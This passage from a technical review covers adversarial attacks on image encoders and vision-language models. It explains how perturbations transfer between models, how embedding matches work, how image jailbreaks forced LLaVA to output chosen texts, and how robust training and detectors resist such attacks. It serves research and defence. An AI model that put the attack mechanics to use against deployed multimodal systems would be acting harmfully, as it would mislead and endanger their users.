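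The translator is a nonlinear network, so its success doesn't show that a rotation would be enough. Murphy and Brostow (2026) test rotations directly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they use averaged Jacobians to find the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. They fit a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then use it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other.

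Adding a rotated direction to the second model's activations changed the scores of about 2,500 other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own direction. The average rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, about 92% of the 0.85 and 0.78 achieved by the best linear map. In Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures, directions from language models changed the reported object in 87% of tests. In image classifiers trained without text, they had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions.

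The agreement didn't extend to the kinds of encoder that most matching experiments use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 agreed with language models less well than networks with randomised layers did. The image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP lost their agreement once Murphy and Brostow removed the contribution of the paired text encoder. Yet in all of these encoders, the activations for ordinary images align with those of language models. Similar embeddings therefore don't imply similar sensitivity, and the effect of a small perturbation depends on sensitivity. But Murphy and Brostow measured sensitivity to changes inside the network, so encoders could still agree more closely in their sensitivity to pixels.

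### Whether a known rotation would restore transfer

In the idealised case, an attacker who knows the rotation Q can fully restore the transfer of an activation perturbation. The attacker adds Q⁻¹δ instead of δ to the second network's activations, and the output changes by (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹δ) = w·δ, the same amount as in the first network.

Murphy and Brostow's experiments apply this correction in practice, but their directions promote ordinary words and are not attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised version of Gupta and colleagues' study presented at ICLR 2026, is more relevant because it tests attacks. It reports that aligning the internal spaces restores transfer both for activation attacks on language models and for image jailbreaks on vision-language models.

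Embedding matching is different, because the attacker doesn't need to know the rotation. Suppose a second encoder f₂ always gives the first encoder's embedding rotated by R. If an altered image x + δ matches the target x_t on the first encoder, then

f₂(x + δ) = R f₁(x + δ) = R f₁(x_t) = f₂(x_t),

so it matches on the second encoder too. If a match fails to transfer, the rotation can't hold for both the altered image and the target, and knowing R wouldn't help. Researchers usually fit such maps to ordinary inputs, where the two encoders may agree far better than they do on adversarial ones. One could test this by fitting a rotation to two encoders' embeddings of ordinary photographs, then measuring how well it predicts the second encoder's embeddings of matched images.

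### Common on every encoder, but not shared

Every encoder can have adversarial examples near every image without any single example working on all encoders. For example, with two independent random projections from 150,528 numbers to 1,024, matching a target image's embedding exactly on either one takes a change of about 8% of the distance between the two images, as calculated earlier. But the change that produces a match on the first projection moves the image's embedding on the second only about 0.7% of the way to the target's.

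An attacker could look for one change that works on both encoders, but it would have to set twice as many outputs. The size of the required change grows with the square root of the number of encoders, reaching 12% of the distance to the target image for two and 26% for ten. With 147 independent encoders, the outputs would determine practically every pixel value, so only the target image itself would match on all of them.

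Trained encoders are not independent, as the results on CLIP show, so matching one image on several of them should take a smaller perturbation than it would if they were. How much smaller depends on how similarly the encoders respond to the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues found that very small perturbations often have little effect on other copies of the same classifier, while larger ones usually affect them too. The perturbations that produced the ImageBind matches were also very small. If embeddings behave like class labels in this respect, many of those perturbations may work only on ImageBind, and an attacker who wants one image to match on several encoders would need a more visible change.

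## Whether training can make encoders resistant

Almost all the encoders described so far were trained in the ordinary way, which doesn't penalise an embedding for moving when the image barely changes. When researchers fine-tuned CLIP with such a penalty, its average accuracy under attacks of 2/255 rose from zero to 46%. Ordinary encoders are therefore almost totally vulnerable partly because of how they are trained. But the fine-tuned encoders still fail on most images at 4/255, and their measured accuracy depends on how well the attacks searched for adversarial examples.

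### Training an embedding to stay put

Adversarial training trains a network on altered images. Each step searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A classifier's loss is computed from labels. Without labels, the loss could be the distance between the embeddings of the altered image and the original, but an encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding.

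Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, as a reference. Their method, called FARE, minimises the average over the training images of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

The new encoder f must give every slightly altered image the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. If it does, systems built on CLIP can switch to it without retraining.

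A one-dimensional case shows which information this loss preserves. Suppose the original encoder multiplies a single input x by w, the new one multiplies it by a, and x follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Under the worst perturbation within the budget ε, the loss is (|w − a||x| + |a|ε)². Its average over x is smallest at a = w if s is above about 1.25ε, and at a = 0 if s is below about 0.8ε. In between, the best weight lies between 0 and w. The encoder therefore keeps directions in which images vary by more than the budget and drops those in which they vary by less, regardless of the size of the original weight.

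### The first robust versions of CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues that uses labels to train the encoder to match each altered image to the text for its class. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method trained on. They used two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks, and ran each for 100 steps.

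| Encoder | Training budget | Unaltered images (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on unaltered images. TeCoA adjusts the embeddings only to suit the ImageNet class names, which can distort them for other categories.

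The averages hide large differences between datasets. At 4/255, the FARE encoder trained at that budget correctly classified 74.4% of images in STL-10, whose ten classes are easy to distinguish, but only 12.7% in a dataset of car models and 2.6% in a dataset of aircraft types. Robust accuracy depends on both how far the embedding moves and how far apart the labels are, so a high score on easy classes doesn't show that the embedding moved very little.

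An encoder can also look robust because it ignores the image. On PCAM, a collection of tissue images in two classes, the same encoder scored 50.0% on unaltered images and 50.2% under both attacks, about what guessing would give. Without PCAM, the encoder's average at 4/255 is 31.0%, and TeCoA's is 30.9%.

The robust encoders also protected LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it output six chosen texts, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each text. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. This test is closer to embedding matching than the label tests are, because the attacker needs one particular output. However, many embeddings might produce the same text.

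LLaVA's score for captioning unaltered MS-COCO photographs also fell with this encoder, from 115.5 to 102.4. Under attack at 4/255, its score was 40.9, compared with 3.1 with the original encoder.

### Later methods and a stronger attack

Most later methods also fine-tune CLIP's image encoder but change the loss or the training data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), for example, uses better text descriptions to guide the training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces labelled ImageNet pictures with a million captioned images from the web. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains the encoder to match each altered image to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch, as in CLIP's original training. The full version also penalises changes in the embeddings and similarity scores.

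They compared several methods on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, with training and test budgets of 1/255. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated gradient steps within the budget, and this test used ten. The figures are averages over 14 datasets.

| Method | Unaltered images (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
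| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 35.9 | 33.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

TGA-ZSR, which uses text to guide the encoder's attention, looked like one of the best defences under PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. Such a gap often means that adversarial perturbations exist but PGD, the simpler attack, misses them because the gradients it follows are misleading. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the other defences by only one or two points.

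FARE did much worse than TeCoA here, although the two were close in the original study. The two studies used different encoders and training budgets, so the ranking may depend on them. In another comparison under AutoAttack, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) gives averages of 37.2% for FARE, 37.6% for TeCoA and 43.9% for the best version of its own method.

The protection also depends on the kind of image. PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 39.4% of attacked ImageNet pictures but 9.6% of those in ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that gap existed before any attack, since its accuracy on unaltered ObjectNet pictures was 21.5%.

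All these methods briefly modify an encoder that was first trained without attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) instead starts with encoders that were adversarially trained at large scale and fits a linear map from their outputs to CLIP's embedding space. These encoders were more robust than other adversarially trained ones under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The paper attributes this to the amount of training data and the use of CLIP's text encoder during that training. TGA-ZSR also did well under ten-step PGD, so the result would be more convincing if it held under a stronger attack.

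### Small budgets and failed attacks

An encoder can resist perturbations of one size and still be fooled by slightly larger ones. Under AutoAttack, the full version of AdvFLYP had an accuracy of 37.7% at 1/255, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. On a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5, roughly the length of the changes that produced the ImageBind matches. These encoders therefore partly resist changes of that size, but offer little protection against changes four times as large, which many people would still overlook.

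Robust accuracy also measures only whether an attack changes the label. To measure resistance to matching, researchers would have to run the matching search on a robust encoder with random pairs of images, then report how close the embeddings came at each budget.

FARE's loss could in principle rule out matches. Suppose that, for every image x, no perturbation δ within the budget can move f(x + δ) further than r from f₀(x). If x + δ matched a target x_t, the original embeddings f₀(x) and f₀(x_t) could be at most 2r apart, so images with original embeddings further apart than that could not be matched. But gradient search finds only a lower bound on r. Schlarmann and colleagues note that their attack on LLaVA was much less successful with 500 steps than with 10,000. Even if the 150 failed attempts were a random sample, the true success rate of that attack could be as high as 2%, and a better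 attack might succeed more often.

Randomised smoothing, which averages the embedding over many noisy copies of the image, gives a guarantee that covers every perturbation. If f always outputs a vector of length 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a perturbation δ can move the exact average by at most about 0.8‖δ‖/σ. With σ = 0.3, moving it by 1 requires a perturbation of length at least 0.375. This bound holds for any such encoder, but it rules out only small perturbations. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of length 0.375 changes each pixel value by about a quarter of a brightness level. Averaging may also remove useful detail from the embedding.

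### Fine-tuning on noise the encoder ignores

Liu and colleagues, who computed the null spaces of vision transformers, also tried to make those transformers more robust by enlarging the set of changes that have little effect on their output. They found a noise vector that had little effect, then trained the network for 40 steps to classify images correctly with this noise added. They repeated the process 20 times with new noise. The noise that could be added with little effect grew larger during training.

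The table gives results for ViT-small on ImageNet. The fast gradient sign attack used a budget of 1/255, and DamageNet is a collection of adversarial images made in advance. Madry's method and TRADES are forms of adversarial training.

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered images (%) | Fast gradient sign attack (%) | DamageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| Random noise | not reported | 23.2 | 29.6 |
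| Null-space noise | 77.5 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial training, Madry | 70.5 | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| Adversarial training, TRADES | 74.0 | 38.9 | 36.3 |

Random noise accounts for about three quarters of the improvement against the gradient attack, so most of it doesn't depend on the null space. Against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, accuracy rose only from 4.6% to 9.4%. For a larger network already trained with a form of adversarial training, null-space noise raised accuracy under the gradient attack from 48.8% to 49.0%.

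The method was more useful for other purposes. It improved accuracy on unaltered images and did better than Madry's method on sketches and several other unusual kinds of picture.

The linear account of encoders would predict the modest gain against attacks. An attacker uses the directions that an encoder amplifies, and training the encoder to respond even less to weak directions doesn't necessarily reduce its response to strong ones. Adversarial training searches for the strong directions and penalises the encoder's response to them.

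### What the explanations predict about training

FARE makes CLIP much more robust by changing its weights but not its number of inputs or outputs, so these dimensions alone don't determine an encoder's sensitivity. Exact collisions, where different images have the same embedding, must remain because any continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has them. Training can only influence which images collide and how far apart those images are.

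According to the adapted boundary-tilting explanation, the sensitivity comes from large singular values of the encoder's Jacobian along directions in which photographs barely vary. If this is right, adversarial training should reduce those values. The results fit this prediction but don't test it directly. A direct test would compare the Jacobians of the original and robust encoders on the same photographs, and check whether the robust encoder relies more on directions in which photographs vary widely.

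If Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is right, accuracy should fall, because the encoder must stop using fragile patterns that are useful on ordinary images. Accuracy fell, and by more at the larger training budget. However, Xing and colleagues point out that fine-tuning CLIP can weaken its general abilities even when the training images are unaltered. On ImageNet, which FARE used for training, accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 70.4%, while average accuracy on the other datasets fell 12 points. Some of that larger drop may therefore come from the narrow training data.

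The superposition account also predicts that robust encoders will represent fewer features, since a network with less overlap has room for fewer. These encoders did lose fine distinctions. FARE's accuracy on unaltered pictures of car models, for example, fell from 77.9% to 63.8%. But an encoder that learned to ignore fine detail would show the same loss with or without superposition, so measuring the overlap before and after training would be more informative.

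According to the codimension explanation, adversarial examples exist because training data lacks examples off the surface on which photographs lie. Adversarial training supplies such examples up to its perturbation budget, so resistance should weaken beyond that budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, against 20-step PGD attacks. A network trained at a budget of 0.1 had 73.0% accuracy under attack at that budget and 8.4% at 0.2, while a network trained at 0.2 still had 68.2% accuracy at 0.2. These results fit the prediction, but much the same results would be expected under any explanation in which training enlarges a safe region around each image.

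The successes of training are consistent with the theorems proving that adversarial examples are inevitable for widely spread data, because photographs occupy only a tiny part of pixel space. The best encoders still fail on more than half of the images at a perturbation size of 2/255, so these successes don't show that complete resistance is possible.

### Geometry as a predictor of robustness

Measuring how a network arranges its internal vectors might reveal a weakness that a single accuracy figure does not show. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, with 45 of the networks each trained against one of three single-step attacks. They reduced the vectors from the second-to-last layer to three dimensions, then measured how far an attack moved each digit and how often the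 original digit was among the ten unaltered digits nearest to the altered copy.

The networks trained against the study's ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that same attack. But their vectors moved furthest on average across the three attacks. At the largest budget, the original digit was among the ten nearest neighbours only 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by geometry.

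The difference in ranking mostly reflects unequal attacks. The ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so few pixels change by the full budget, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes almost every pixel by that amount. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the first and 23.2 under the second. When all the networks faced the fast gradient sign attack at the largest budget, the two measures agreed:

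| Training | Accuracy lost (points) | Relative movement of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Against the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Against the fast gradient sign attack | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Durgule's title refers to a different kind of geometry, namely how the classifier's loss grows during an attack and whether successive gradients point the same way. The study measured both at each step of an attack. The two robust networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that these measurements alone don't determine robustness.

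But the losses came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks had almost equal accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%), so similar losses are to be expected. The gradients are better evidence for the conclusion. Their average similarity over the first step was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, so steady gradients aren't a sign of greater robustness.

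Neither study tests whether geometry can predict an encoder's resistance to matching. Both used small classifiers, and Durgule didn't measure embeddings. Salvatore and colleagues used a third geometric measure, the dimension of concept regions, and found that it was lower in robust networks. They also tested mainly classifiers.

### Detecting altered images from their embeddings

A detector can reject suspicious images without changing the encoder. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks push embeddings into regions where ordinary ones are rare. Their detector measures this in four ways, including the distance to the nearest ordinary embeddings. They report that it detects attacks that change only the image, attacks that change both image and text, and adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector.

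If an adversarial image had exactly the same embedding as an ordinary photograph, a detector that uses only the final embedding couldn't tell them apart. Three of GeoDetect's four measures use only the image encoder's output. The fourth also uses earlier layers, where the two images may still differ, although an attacker could try to match those layers too. Real matches are approximate, and a detector might pick up the remaining difference between the embeddings if it points in an unusual direction.

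Other detectors test how the embedding responds to noise. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that weak noise moves the CLIP embeddings of attacked images slightly less than those of ordinary ones, while strong noise moves them much more. The experiments covered PGD attacks on the label and attacks that push the encoder's internal vectors away from their original values, with budgets of 1/255 to 8/255. Similarly, the ImageBind matches kept their false labels under weak noise and lost them under stronger noise. This test could expose even an exact match, because it examines the area around the input. The signal largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the test can't simply be added to them as a second defence.

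CLIP can also detect attacks on other networks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares an image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of text prompts. The study tested seven attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, against four image classifiers. Those attacks aimed to change a classifier's label, but an attacker with access to CLIP could also try to control the embedding the detector relies on.
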